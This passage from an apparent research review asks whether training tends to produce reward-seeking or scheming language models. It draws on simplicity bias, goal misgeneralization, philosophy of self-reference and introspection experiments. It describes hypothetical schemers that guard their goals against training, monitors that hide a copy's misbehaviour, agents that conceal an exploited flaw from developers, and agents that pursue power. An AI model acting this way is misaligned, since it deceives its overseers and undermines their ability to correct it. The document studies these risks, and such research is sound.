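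The method can detect larger differences. When Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier to fit its training set but do badly on new pictures, the weights that behaved like this classifier filled a smaller volume than those that behaved like a normal one. This agrees with the idea that training tends to find simple solutions because they fill more volume. But they call the strongest version of the idea, in which training picks solutions exactly in proportion to their volume and their fit to the data, "likely false" for real networks. They also suggest that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, may partly undo the bias towards simple solutions by compensating for the way a network's design gives simple functions more volume.

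### Newer evidence on transformers

The early experiments used networks very different from the transformers that underlie language models. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network for processing sequences. They measured simplicity by sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. The networks had to learn a rule from inputs with some bits randomly flipped, then apply it to clean inputs.

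Transformers did much better than LSTMs when the rule was a majority vote among a few bits. In one comparison, the middle-ranked of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs. With randomly chosen rules, however, transformers usually failed on clean inputs, even though their predictions on noisy inputs were nearly as good as possible. In such cases a simpler rule often predicts noisy data at least as well as the true one, and the transformers learned the simpler rule. In another task, designed so that a wrong rule scored about as well as the right one on noisy data, the transformers learned the wrong rule.

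In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (October 2026) also found a stronger bias towards simplicity in transformers than in plain networks without attention. The networks had to work out which half of a string of bits mattered, and then whether that half contained an odd or even number of 1s. Transformers coped better with noise, but they struggled to learn the more complex rules even with a lot of data, while the plain networks kept improving as the data grew. The comparison is confounded because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting, and they trained with weight decay and a lower learning rate.

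Other research suggests that the bias depends on design choices and on the task. Paren cites Teney and colleagues, who built networks with activation functions that favour complex functions. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, a 2025 paper on training transformers to have short descriptions, lists six studies of simplicity bias in neural networks but cites Nikankin and colleagues (2025) as an example of its absence. By contrast, *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that keeping a network's weights as small as possible already favours short programs very strongly. Weight decay encourages smaller weights, but ordinary training doesn't find the smallest ones that would work.

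### An exchange rate that changes during training

Most of these experiments involve networks that learn from correct answers. A reinforcement learning agent learns from reward, and Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend a theory of learning to this case. For an idealised learner that has seen n episodes, they score each region of similar policies by

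F = nG + λ log n

Lower scores are better. G is the policy's regret, or how far its average reward falls short of the best possible. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures the policy's complexity by how precisely its weights have to be set. If a policy keeps working when many weights change slightly, its λ is low.

For two policies that earn the same reward, the formula favours the simpler one by odds of n^(Δλ) to 1, where n is the number of episodes and Δλ is the difference in complexity. A difference of 1 gives odds of a million to one after a million episodes, and ten million to one after ten million. So for goals that earn exactly the same reward, simplicity matters more as training continues.

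These odds can be enormous even for Carlsmith's 50 parameters. In the simplest case, each parameter that must be set precisely adds a half to λ, so 50 more would add 25. After a million episodes, the odds would be 10¹⁵⁰ to 1. This assumes that the other goal leaves all 50 parameters completely free, which may be far from true if the rest of the network uses them.

The result is different if one policy earns even slightly more reward, because n grows much faster than log n. Suppose the better policy is more complex by 100 and earns 0.01 more reward per episode. The idealised learner prefers the simpler policy until about 117,000 episodes and the better one after that. If the difference is only 0.001, the switch comes at about 1.4 million episodes. In the coding agent, a drive to write working code might therefore persist for a long time despite a few faulty tests if it is simpler than the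 alternatives, but long enough training would replace it.

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on an agent that moves a mouse through an 11-by-11 grid to reach some cheese. In their main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the other 60%. The agent usually went through three stages. It first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and took the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Over 25 runs, the average estimate of λ rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third, while regret fell with each new stage.

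During the last stage λ gradually fell again, although the agent's behaviour hardly changed. Training apparently kept simplifying the network after there was almost no reward left to gain. This gives some support to Redwood Research's idea that unused parts of a schemer could atrophy, though the agent here was a mouse in a grid and had no long-term plans. Elliott and colleagues also point out that a general habit of acquiring resources might be simpler than many behaviours tailored to separate environments, so training could favour the habit even if it earned somewhat less reward.

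Researchers don't yet know how closely gradient descent follows the idealised learner. The grid experiment confirms the predicted order of the stages but doesn't show that the formula gives the right odds.

### Whether a bias about functions is a bias about goals

The experiments compare complete functions, which are tables of what a network does with every input. A goal is only one part of the process that produces such a table. An agent that plans how to make paperclips might have a short goal and a compact planner, but its behaviour would vary greatly between situations. A Lempel-Ziv measure of its actions could give a high complexity score, even though a programmer could describe the agent briefly.

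A rule with a short description can still be hard to learn. One example is the rule "answer yes if an odd number of these 4 bits are 1", where the 4 bits come from a string of 20. There are 4,845 ways to choose the 4 bits, so specifying them takes only about 12 bits of information. Yet when Peters and colleagues added noise to the inputs, both transformers and LSTMs failed to learn this rule in a large fraction of runs. The rule is highly sensitive for one that depends on only 4 bits, because flipping any of them changes the answer. If training favours low sensitivity more than short descriptions, the length of a goal's description is a poor guide to whether training will produce it.

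The choice of simplicity measure also affects the case for expecting scheming. Description length favours a schemer with a very short goal, while low sensitivity, as Belrose and Pope noted, counts against an agent that changes its behaviour sharply at a real opportunity. This objection is weaker if signs of such an opportunity are rare, because a function can have low average sensitivity and still change abruptly on a few inputs.

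Carlsmith points out that simple theories tend to be true, whereas no goal is true, which removes one reason to expect simple goals. But random networks are biased towards simplicity before they have seen any data. A bias that comes from the way weights produce behaviour could affect every part of a network, including any part that stores a goal, even if simplicity has no benefit there. A bias towards simple goals is therefore still possible, but it would be a side effect that researchers would have to measure separately.

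### Coins, mazes and monsters

The closest existing evidence comes from games in which two or more goals earn the same reward in training. In CoinRun, where an agent learned to run right instead of going to the coin, Langosco and colleagues thought the agent had learned the goal that was easier for it. Their paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), also describes an agent that learned to reach a yellow line in mazes. When later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem. Colour may be simpler than shape for the agent, even if a person finds them equally simple, because each pixel contains its colour, while recognising a shape means comparing many pixels.

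A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the original CoinRun experiment with 100,000 training levels. The agent still got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but this is weak evidence that it cared about coins, because a baseline agent got it in 55.5% and the difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that training with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to go to coins anywhere. A small loss of reward from ignoring the coin was apparently enough to overcome the advantage of the simpler goal.

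An experiment with more than two candidate goals gave a similar result. An agent had to collect apples in a grid with five monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes were short, so monsters were nearly always present. In longer tests, the agent kept collecting shields after the last monster had gone. It behaved as though it had learned "collect apples and shields" rather than "collect apples, and collect shields while there are monsters", though both goals had worked in training. In a different grid, an agent rewarded for chopping trees began by chopping every tree it could. It later learned to leave about six standing so that more would grow back, which earned more reward in the long run.

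These results fit a bias towards simple goals, but they don't provide a value for a. In most of the games, the experimenters judged which goal was simpler by intuition, sometimes after seeing which one the agent learned. The agents also had to learn their concepts and goals at the same time. Trinh and Nguyen (2024) examined a CoinRun agent in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* and found signs that its internal state did not represent the coin at all. Such an agent never had a choice between a pointer to the coin and a pointer to the right-hand end. It avoided learning the whole concept of a coin, which requires much more of training than a pointer does.

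A pretrained language model already has concepts of coins, tests and reward, so the CoinRun result may exaggerate how strongly such a model would favour the simpler goal. To measure the bias that matters for Carlsmith's 50 bits, experimenters would need to start with a model that has the concepts for both goals, reward only actions that serve both goals equally well, and count how often the model pursues each goal over many runs. They would also need to measure the length of each pointer independently of the result.

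## What it costs a network to represent itself and to aim at its own reward

Unlike a pointer to coins, a pointer to the agent's own reward also has to distinguish its target from every other model's reward. The 20 bits in the invented example with 40 environments didn't include this part, which could add almost nothing or more bits than the rest of the pointer. How much it adds depends partly on whether "I" is just another description, a question philosophers have argued about since the 1970s.

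### Why "I" is not one more description

John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) opens with a story set in a supermarket. Perry followed a trail of sugar along the floor, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. As Perry circled a tall counter, the trail grew thicker. Eventually he realized that he was the shopper, so he stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart.

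Perry had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Perry argues that no description can replace "I" in this explanation. The belief that John Perry is making a mess would explain why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which uses "I" again. Even if he thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, he would still have to believe that he was that philosopher. The description could even be false, if he had forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different shop.

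"Now" and "here" work the same way. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon can still be sitting in his office at noon. He gets up only when he comes to believe that the meeting is starting now. Two lost campers can agree with every sentence in their guidebook and still disagree about which lake is in front of them.

David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every fact about their world that is the same for everyone in it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something, even though he already knew all of those facts about the world.

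Lewis argues that desires work like this too. Suppose both gods like their world exactly as it is. If one of them also wants to be the god on the tallest mountain, he wants something more without wanting the world to be any different. Lewis therefore treats every desire as a desire to have some property. Someone who wants to be healthy wants a property that some people have and others lack. Wanting there to be many paperclips is wanting to live in a world with many paperclips, which is a property that everyone in such a world has. On this account, an impersonal desire is a special case of a self-locating one.

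One can put this idea in symbols by letting a goal assign a score U(w, c) to each world w and each position c in it. For the coding agent, a position might be one episode. The goal "I get reward this episode" is then

U(w, c) = r(c)

where r(c) is the reward in episode c. The paperclip goal gives the same score at every position in a world, so it can ignore c.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that Perry and Lewis did not show that "I" is special. According to a review of their 2013 book *The Inessential Indexical* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they regard the two gods as one more case of a puzzle that Gottlob Frege made famous. Someone can believe that the morning star is bright and doubt that the evening star is, without realising that both are Venus. Any two names for one thing can cause this confusion, even when one of them is "I".

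Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Understanding 'I'*, also give an example of an action that seems to need no thought about oneself. Herman believes that Nora is in danger and that she will be safe if the door is closed. He doesn't want her to get hurt, so he closes the door. He needn't think about Herman, or even about Nora being Herman's daughter. They suggest that an intention leads to behaviour when it matches something in the agent's inventory of possible actions, and that the agent doesn't have to notice the match.

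Critics reply that an explanation without "I" is incomplete, at least when the action concerns the agent. François might believe that François is about to be shot, and stay where he is because he doesn't realise that he is François. Cappelen and Dever answer that every explanation of an action assumes normal conditions. Alex picks up a glass because she wants water. She wouldn't if she believed that lifting it would cause everyone on Earth to be tortured, but the explanation doesn't have to mention that she lacks this belief.

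Torre and Weber (2019), in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, defend the distinction by pointing out that objective information can solve Frege's puzzle. A person who learns enough astronomy discovers that the two stars are one planet, but the gods already have all the objective information and are still ignorant. This seems a good reply about knowledge, but it doesn't address the example of Herman. A coding agent that wants the tests to pass is in much the same position as Herman.

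### Picking out one episode by description

A goal about the agent's own reward looks expensive if the agent has to identify its episode by a description that anyone could use. Suppose that developers train it for a billion episodes and that each has a number. Specifying one of them takes

log₂(1,000,000,000) ≈ 30 bits

Similar calculations appear in anthropics, the study of what observers can infer from their own existence and position. Marcus Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that a theory of the universe can't predict what anybody will see unless it also specifies where the observer is. A theory that contains every possible universe could fit in a few lines, but it would be useless without a way to locate ours. Hutter therefore adds the length of a theory's laws and initial conditions to the length of the description of the observer's location,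 and prefers the theory with the shortest total.

The locations are short. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking out one person among seven billion takes 33. Hutter estimates about 75 bits for the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed. In *Summary of UDASSA*, an account of a related approach, Hal Finney likewise expects the shortest description of an observer to have two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer from it. In that approach, each extra bit roughly halves the probability.

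Thirty extra bits would take up almost none of a large network's capacity. But if training halved a goal's probability for each extra bit, they would make the goal about a billion times less likely. If training halved the probability only once for every ten extra bits, they would make it 8 times less likely.

A deeper problem with the calculation is that storing an episode's number wouldn't help the agent, because the same weights run in all billion episodes. An agent whose weights contained the number 417 would pursue the reward of episode 417 in every other episode too, and training would reinforce this only once, in episode 417 itself. A list of all the numbers would take 30 billion bits, and the agent still wouldn't know which entry applied to it. It needs a rule for working out which episode it is in from what it sees.

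*The Presumptuous Philosopher*, an essay on anthropics, describes two ways to pick out an observer. One is to give the observer's location. The other is to describe a type of observer, search the world for matches and choose one from the list. The coding agent can do most of this search by reading its instructions. If developers run 16 attempts at each task, the instructions narrow a billion episodes down to 16, and 4 more bits are enough to pick out one. The attempts soon diverge, so the agent's own work may narrow the list to one.

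Perry's point applies even to an agent with a complete description of its episode. The agent also has to treat the episode that fits the description as the one it is in, and no further description can supply this link. Descriptions therefore can't fully explain self-reference, because an agent that had only descriptions would, like the two gods, be unable to locate itself in what it describes.

### Why "this one" may need no description

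A network may instead get the link without having to learn it separately. Everything the coding agent reads during a task comes from the present episode, and the update afterwards depends on that episode's reward. If part of the network predicts "the score" from the text so far, its prediction will be about the present episode, even though nothing in the network specifies which episode that is.

Hutter compares this to a young child who believes that it is the centre of the world. The child's position is always (0, 0, 0), which takes no effort to specify. The child later learns that it is one person among billions and begins to need coordinates.

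Perry has come to emphasise a similar point. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), he denies ever having claimed that people need a mental word for "I" in order to act. A man in a bar who sees a full mug in front of him learns a fact about himself, that he has beer within reach. He can pick it up and drink without any inner symbol for himself, because what he sees depends on where he is and the arm he moves is his own. Perry calls such a design efficient. Evolution could use one design for millions of creatures in different places because each creature's perceptions and actions concern its own surroundings. Developers similarly use one set of weights for a billion episodes.

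The philosopher David Kaplan's theory of indexicals, which Perry uses to explain this, shows why the network has so much less to learn. Kaplan gives each indexical a character, a function that takes a context and returns what the word refers to there. For "I", the function returns the speaker. A network that learned one such function could use it in every episode without needing a list of episodes.

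A language model has probably learned something like this function already, because predicting a conversation well requires tracking who "I" refers to in each line. But it learned this from other people's conversations. OracleBot could also work out who "I" was in any transcript without connecting the answer to its own behavior.

If an agent's goal covers only the present episode by default, an impersonal goal may be the one that takes extra learning. To want reward for model X wherever it runs, the agent has to represent episodes it can't see and value the rewards in them. This earns it no more reward in the present episode than the goal "get the score" does.

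But pretraining weakens this argument. A CoinRun agent resembles Hutter's young child because it has only ever seen the game from its own position. A language model reads descriptions of the world from millions of standpoints before it has any task, and learns about its own place in that world afterwards. An impersonal concept such as "software that works" may therefore be as easy for it to use as "the tests in front of me".

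The free link also has a limit, because it works only when there is one candidate score. Suppose eight agents share a codebase, and a log file lists a reward for each. "The score" is now ambiguous, and the agent has to find its own line, as Perry had to work out which shopper had the torn sack. Choosing among eight lines takes 3 bits, which the agent's instructions will usually supply by identifying it as, say, agent 5.

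An agent that has only seen one score may not have learned to prefer its own score to others', because the goals "raise the score", "raise my score" and "raise the scores of all of us" would have led to the same actions throughout its training. So for a capable language model, the 30 bits seem to be the wrong thing to worry about. A goal about the present episode's reward can take few bits to specify, but that doesn't determine which scores the agent cares about.

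### Which self the goal is about

Lewis noticed that people have a version of this problem. His example is an insomniac who lies awake all night wondering what time it is, though he knows the date and knows that he spends the whole night awake. Lewis concludes that a brief stage of the person, such as the stage at 3:49 a.m., lacks the knowledge, rather than the whole person. Desires can belong to stages as well. The evening Lewis finishes a year's graduate admissions, he will sit by the fire, glad that the work is over. His earlier stages know just as well when it ends, but they are discontented because for them it isn't over yet.

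A language model can be divided in more ways than a person can. The table lists five things "me" might refer to, starting with the one that matters to an agent that seeks return on the action.

| "Me" refers to | "My reward" then covers |
|---|---|
| This action | The rewards that count towards this action |
| This episode | The reward that all the actions in the episode share |
| This instance | Every reward that one running copy of the model gets |
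| These weights | The rewards of every copy that runs on the same weights |
| All models with this name | The rewards of other versions too, including later ones |

An instance can take part in several episodes, for example if developers score its confession separately from its work. An episode can also involve several instances. Redwood Research points out that one shared reward might depend on the work in many transcripts.

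The wider selves make for slightly more complicated goals. Reward for everything on the agent's weights is

U(w, c) = Σ r(c′)

where the sum covers every episode c′ that runs on the same weights as c. The agent needs a notion of "the same weights" and has to care about a total, while the narrow goal r(c) needs neither. But a model that has read about machine learning has both ideas already. If it has a concept for each of the five selves, choosing one takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Such a small difference could easily matter less than which self the model happened to think of first.

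The choice greatly affects behaviour. Redwood Research uses the term "terminal allies" for actions that unconditionally work towards the same thing. If an agent seeks reward on the episode, its allies are the other actions in that episode. If developers used such an agent to monitor another copy of the same model, it would have no reason to hide the copy's misbehaviour, as long as it expected reward for reporting it. A monitor that wanted reward for all copies might hide the misbehaviour.

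How long the agent believes its episode will last also matters. An agent that expects its reward after building one training environment has little time to seize power first. But if it regards its whole deployment as a single episode, power could be useful to it even though its goal is about that episode alone.

### Wide selves from pretraining, narrow ones from reinforcement learning

The March 2026 essay on reward-seekers discusses which of these scopes training is likely to produce. It defines an on-episode reward-seeker as a model that seeks reward only in the current episode, and a beyond-episode reward-seeker as one that seeks reward for some larger self.

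Early training favours a broad concept of self. Texts about AI usually refer to a model in the singular, by name. Developers then often train the model to have a consistent character, which all of its copies share. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, for instance, is meant to give them a stable foundation of identity. If most reinforcement learning comes after this, a model that begins to think about "my reward" may already take "my" to cover everything that runs on its weights, or every model that shares its name.

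Reinforcement learning can then penalise a model that counts later episodes and other copies as part of itself, mainly when episodes affect one another. Such a model may give up reward in the current episode to benefit the others, which an on-episode reward-seeker doesn't do. Suppose it cheats on a task and then, in a separate episode, has to report on its conduct. It may keep quiet so that developers don't fix the flaw it used, and so get a lower score for the report. On a shared codebase, it may help other copies at the expense of its own part. It may also spend effort on changing how an evaluator will behave in later episodes, which earns no reward now and may lead to a penalty if a monitor notices.

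Under this pressure, a model's goal might shrink to the present episode, or the model might learn goal-guarding, which means sacrificing some progress toward its goal during training so that training won't change the goal. If developers keep the episodes separate, the pressure may be too weak to cause either, and a goal that extends beyond the episode could survive. According to the essay, the pressure is weak in the training methods of early 2026 but will probably grow as developers train more agents together.

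There are several reasons to expect the goal to shrink. The two kinds of reward-seeker aim at the same thing, so a small update to the model's idea of itself might be enough to turn one into the other. Pretraining and character training may also leave that idea weak. In addition, a model that wants reward for all of its copies is tempted to act on that goal during training, because it can get some reward immediately by covering for another copy. Whenever this lowers its own reward, training weakens the motive. A model that wants paperclips takes no such risks, because it knows that it can't get any during training.

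Because the two goals are so close, a model can also easily shift back. If an on-episode reward-seeker starts to count slightly more as part of itself, its behavior within an episode hardly changes, so it has little reason to resist the shift. Notes passed between copies during deployment might gradually widen what it cares about after developers have finished most of their tests. A goal-guarding model also has an advantage in those tests because it has a reason to look harmless.

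The essay's author gives tentative credences for near-future models, considering only these three kinds of reward-seeker.

| Kind of reward-seeker | Credence |
|---|---|
| On-episode | 55% |
| Beyond-episode, with goal-guarding | 25% |
| Beyond-episode, without goal-guarding | 20% |

The essay favours the on-episode kind mainly because near-future models probably won't be able to guard their goals very well, their idea of themselves seems easy to change, and some training episodes will probably interact. As a sign that the weights don't fix a model's idea of itself, the essay mentions that Claude 4.6 Opus occasionally expressed concern about the end of a conversation.

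These figures don't measure how likely a model is to seek reward at all, and the small saving in bits from a narrow self has little effect on them. Beyond-episode reward-seekers get 45% between them. Developers control most of what separates the three kinds, such as whether agents train together and how early character training comes.

### Experiments on what models know about themselves

How much training must add to give a model a self-referential goal depends on how much the model already knows about itself. Laine and colleagues built the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024 to measure this self-knowledge. According to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), the dataset has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories and tests both question answering and instruction following. The survey also describes an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models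 on a description of a test, without any examples, and the models could then pass it. GamerFriend did roughly the same when it was given a description of its new reward.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model has information about itself that another model can't learn by studying it. They asked models to predict features of their own answers without writing out any reasoning first. For example, they asked whether a model's answer would be odd or even if it had to continue the sequence "1, 4, 6". They also asked what the second character of an answer would be, and whether the model would pick the option that brought more wealth.

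Before fine-tuning, the models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of task, where GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained models on 30,000 examples of each other's behaviour.

| Model whose answers were the target | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
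|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it was much worse at predicting Llama's behaviour than Llama itself was. More data didn't close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2%. In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about itself. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

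*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers a different explanation for results like these. Two models may differ in their training data or inductive biases, which could make one better at predicting itself without introspection. The comparison in both directions rules out the simplest form of this objection, that one model is just a better predictor. But each model could still find its own habits easier to learn because the predictor and the model being predicted have the same biases. The result of the test with changed behaviour is harder to explain this way, although 35.4% is far from reliable self-knowledge.

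Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To predict the second character of its answer, a model may start computing the answer and read off the character. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, because a model can't compute a whole story before producing its first word. It also fits the view that self-reference requires little extra from a network, since a model that simulates itself needs no description of which model it is. The only computation it can run is its own.

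For the same reason, accurate self-prediction is weak evidence that a model has a concept of itself. The trained models improved on one task in the Situational Awareness Dataset that resembled their training, but not consistently on the others. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would give in when a user questioned their answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

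A separate line of research began with *Tell me about yourself* (2025). Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in a particular way, such as writing insecure code, and found that the models could describe the behaviour without being trained to describe it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues asked how small a change to the network could produce this effect.

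The researchers trained a rank-1 adapter in a single layer and compared it with a much larger adapter across all layers. A rank-1 adapter keeps the network's own weights fixed and adds the product of two lists of numbers to one grid of weights. For a grid of 4,000 by 14,000, the two lists contain 18,000 numbers, while the grid contains 56 million. The researchers then asked the models questions such as "How secure is the code you write?" and measured the share of answers that correctly described the new behaviour.

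| Behaviour in training | Small adapter, one layer | Large adapter, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky gambles | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 85% | 82% |
| Getting a user to say "ring" | 66% | 72% |
| Getting a user to say "spring" | 56% | 68% |

The adapter had to produce the behaviour as well as make the description possible, so the description alone required at most a tiny fraction of the network's capacity. Bozoukov and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the adapter with a steering vector, a single list of numbers that they added to the network's activations.

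Some of this could have a less interesting explanation. A vector that pushed the model towards risk in general could make it choose risky gambles and also answer "risk" when somebody asks which it prefers. The model would then describe itself correctly without introspection. A similar explanation could apply to the code questions if the vector mainly makes the idea of insecurity more prominent.

Bozoukov and colleagues also looked for a common "self" component by comparing the vectors for risky gambles and insecure code. Vectors found by the same method pointed in almost unrelated directions, with cosine similarities between −0.01 and 0.02, where 1 would mean the same direction. A vector from one task produced correct self-descriptions in the other only 10% to 22% of the time. The researchers suggest that models may adopt separate self-aware personas for different contexts and lack a unified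 self-awareness.

But the vectors represent only what fine-tuning added. If the original network already had a general way to answer questions about itself, both fine-tuned models would have inherited it, and it wouldn't appear in either vector. The result therefore shows that training didn't need to add a common self component, but the network may already have had one.

Several studies from 2026 examine models' access to their own internal activity. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites two from Anthropic, Jack Lindsey's *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* and a follow-up on its mechanisms. It also cites Fornasiere and colleagues, who report that language models recognise certain kinds of noise in their activations. Other researchers are more sceptical. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel call their paper on introspection "a reality check", while Lederman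 and Mahowald argue that the introspection that emerges in AI is "content-agnostic". If they are right, a model may notice something about its internal state without learning much about what that state represents.

The experiments suggest that training probably wouldn't have to build self-reference from nothing to give a model a goal about its own reward. Models already connect some facts about themselves to what they output, and a very small change can give them a new behaviour that they describe correctly. But none of these experiments gave a model a choice between its own reward and something else. A model that can predict its own answers, or report that its code is insecure, may still have no goal about itself.

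The experiments also bear on wider selves, such as an agent that seeks reward for all its copies. Such an agent gains from predicting what the other copies will do, since it can't always communicate with them. Simulating itself might help, because each copy could predict another by working out what it would do in the other's place. Binder and colleagues tested whether their trained models had become better at coordinating with copies of themselves and found no clear improvement. Those 2024 models had to predict themselves without written reasoning, so newer models that can reason at length may do better.

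## Whether more varied training favours reward-seeking

Language models know a lot about graders before reinforcement learning begins, but they may rarely think about them while working. *Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, predicts that training is more likely to make models think about graders often if it covers more kinds of task. This prediction doesn't depend on how many bits a goal takes up. It builds on Redwood Research's point that training can strengthen a drive for reward on every task, but can strengthen a narrow drive only on some tasks.

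The essay counts a model as a reward-seeker if, in many environments, it habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts on that reasoning. The model may want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, so the term includes schemers.

### A race in one environment

The essay sorts a model's attempts at a task into those where it reasons about reward and those where it doesn't. Its expected reward is

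R = p·s + (1 − p)·l

The chance that the model reasons about reward on a given attempt is p. The reward-seeking skill s is its average reward when it does, and the local skill l is its average reward when it relies on habits suited to the environment. Both skills range from 0 to 1. The skill gap is s − l.

Training changes all three quantities. The essay describes each by its log-odds, which for p is ln(p / (1 − p)). If training moves the log-odds in the direction that raises R fastest, they change at these rates:

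log-odds of p: kₚ · p(1 − p)(s − l)

log-odds of s: kₛ · p · s(1 − s)

log-odds of l: kₗ · (1 − p) · l(1 − l)

The essay calls the constants kₚ, kₛ and kₗ learnabilities. A high kₗ, for example, means that local habits improve quickly with practice. The factors p and 1 − p appear because a skill improves only on attempts that use it.

Reward-seeking can lose even when it works better, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the coding agent thinks about the grader in 1% of its attempts (p = 0.01), and earns 0.6 when it does and 0.3 when it doesn't (l = 0.3). With every learnability set to 1, the log-odds of p start to rise at 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.003 per unit of training time. The log-odds of l start to rise 70 times as fast, at 0.99 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.208.

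The habits catch up with reward-seeking after about 5.3 units of time. By then p has risen only from 1% to 1.01%. Even if the skill gap had stayed at 0.3, p would have needed about 360 units to reach 50%. Once the habits are ahead, training starts to lower p.

Reward-seeking can still win in a single environment if the local habits improve slowly enough. It can also win without an initial skill gap if the agent gets better at reward-seeking very quickly. One commenter on the essay suggested that this might happen because an agent that thinks explicitly about reward may try more effective strategies, even if its first attempts fail. But the commenter also thought it quite plausible that narrower drives would make the best strategies easier to notice.

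### How more environments change the winner

Transfer means that learning in one environment carries over to others. The essay's model allows different amounts of transfer for thinking about reward, the skill of reward-seeking, and the local skills.

Suppose the agent trains in N environments at once, all with the same starting numbers. Suppose also that when training in one environment makes the agent think about the grader more, the increase carries over equally to all the others, but neither skill transfers. The log-odds of p then rise N times as fast, while each local habit improves at the same speed as before.

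Reward-seeking wins roughly if p reaches 50% before the habits catch up, because it gets most of the practice from then on. With the numbers above, this takes about 130 environments, or more if p starts lower.

| Initial value of p | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 130 |
| 0.1% | About 1,200 |
| 0.01% | About 12,000 |

These figures are slightly too high, because the calculation keeps s at 0.6 and leaves out the practice that the habits lose as p grows. When p is a tenth as large, a tenth as many attempts contain the thought that training could reinforce, so it takes about ten times as many environments to compensate. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the points lie almost on a straight line.

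*Physics of RL* also found a nearly straight line, using its own choice of numbers. It then simulated varied environments by placing each at a point in an abstract space and making transfer weaker between points that were farther apart. The line stayed nearly straight, with a similar slope, for several arrangements of the points. The simulations don't predict how many environments a real developer would need, because the author rescaled the distances to keep the numbers manageable.

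If the skill of reward-seeking transfers too, fewer environments are enough. With 100 environments, the 1% of attempts that involve the grader add up to as much practice as one whole environment provides. The agent could then improve at predicting graders about as fast as it improves any single habit.

The same effect would appear if a developer had a fixed training budget. If the developer spread a million attempts evenly over 100 environments, only 10,000 could train a habit specific to any one environment, but all million could train a way of thinking that the environments share.

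The result depends heavily on the habits being local. If they transferred as well as everything else, adding identical environments would speed up training without changing its outcome. Even slight transfer could change the result. Suppose each environment passes on 2% of its improvement in local skill to every other. The boost to p can then never exceed 50 times the boost to the habits, however many environments the developers add, and that is too little for an agent that starts at 1%. Real programming habits, such as rerunning the tests after every edit, surely transfer between projects by much more than 2%. The argument that extra tasks favour reward-seeking is therefore stronger when the tasks are very different from one another than when they are similar.

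### What the model leaves out

The author says the assumptions may be unrealistic and warns against taking the details too seriously. Real attempts don't divide neatly into those with reward-seeking and those without, and the effects of transfer from many environments may not be additive. The prediction also assumes that the model is intelligent enough to work out what earns reward and that developers don't penalise long reasoning.

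The assumption that the two skills are separate seems especially doubtful. An agent that has worked out what the grader rewards must still write the program, so practice at programming should raise s as well as l. In a footnote, the author considers a version in which local practice helps reward-seeking but not the reverse, which makes it easier for reward-seeking to win. In the worked example, the habits might then never overtake reward-seeking, because each improvement in them would help reward-seeking too.

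Another commenter wanted the model to include a penalty for each skill learned. If reward-seeking works everywhere and local skills don't, an agent can get the same performance with a much smaller penalty by learning the one general skill, even if that skill was rare at first. But if reward-seeking only works on top of local skill, learning it may not be worth the penalty, since an agent that already programs well would gain more from improving its programming slightly than from learning to seek reward.

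So sharing between the skills helps reward-seeking in the author's version, but could hurt it once skills carry a penalty. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much the work the grader prefers differs from good work. If the two hardly differ, thinking about the grader adds little to what a good programmer would do anyway.

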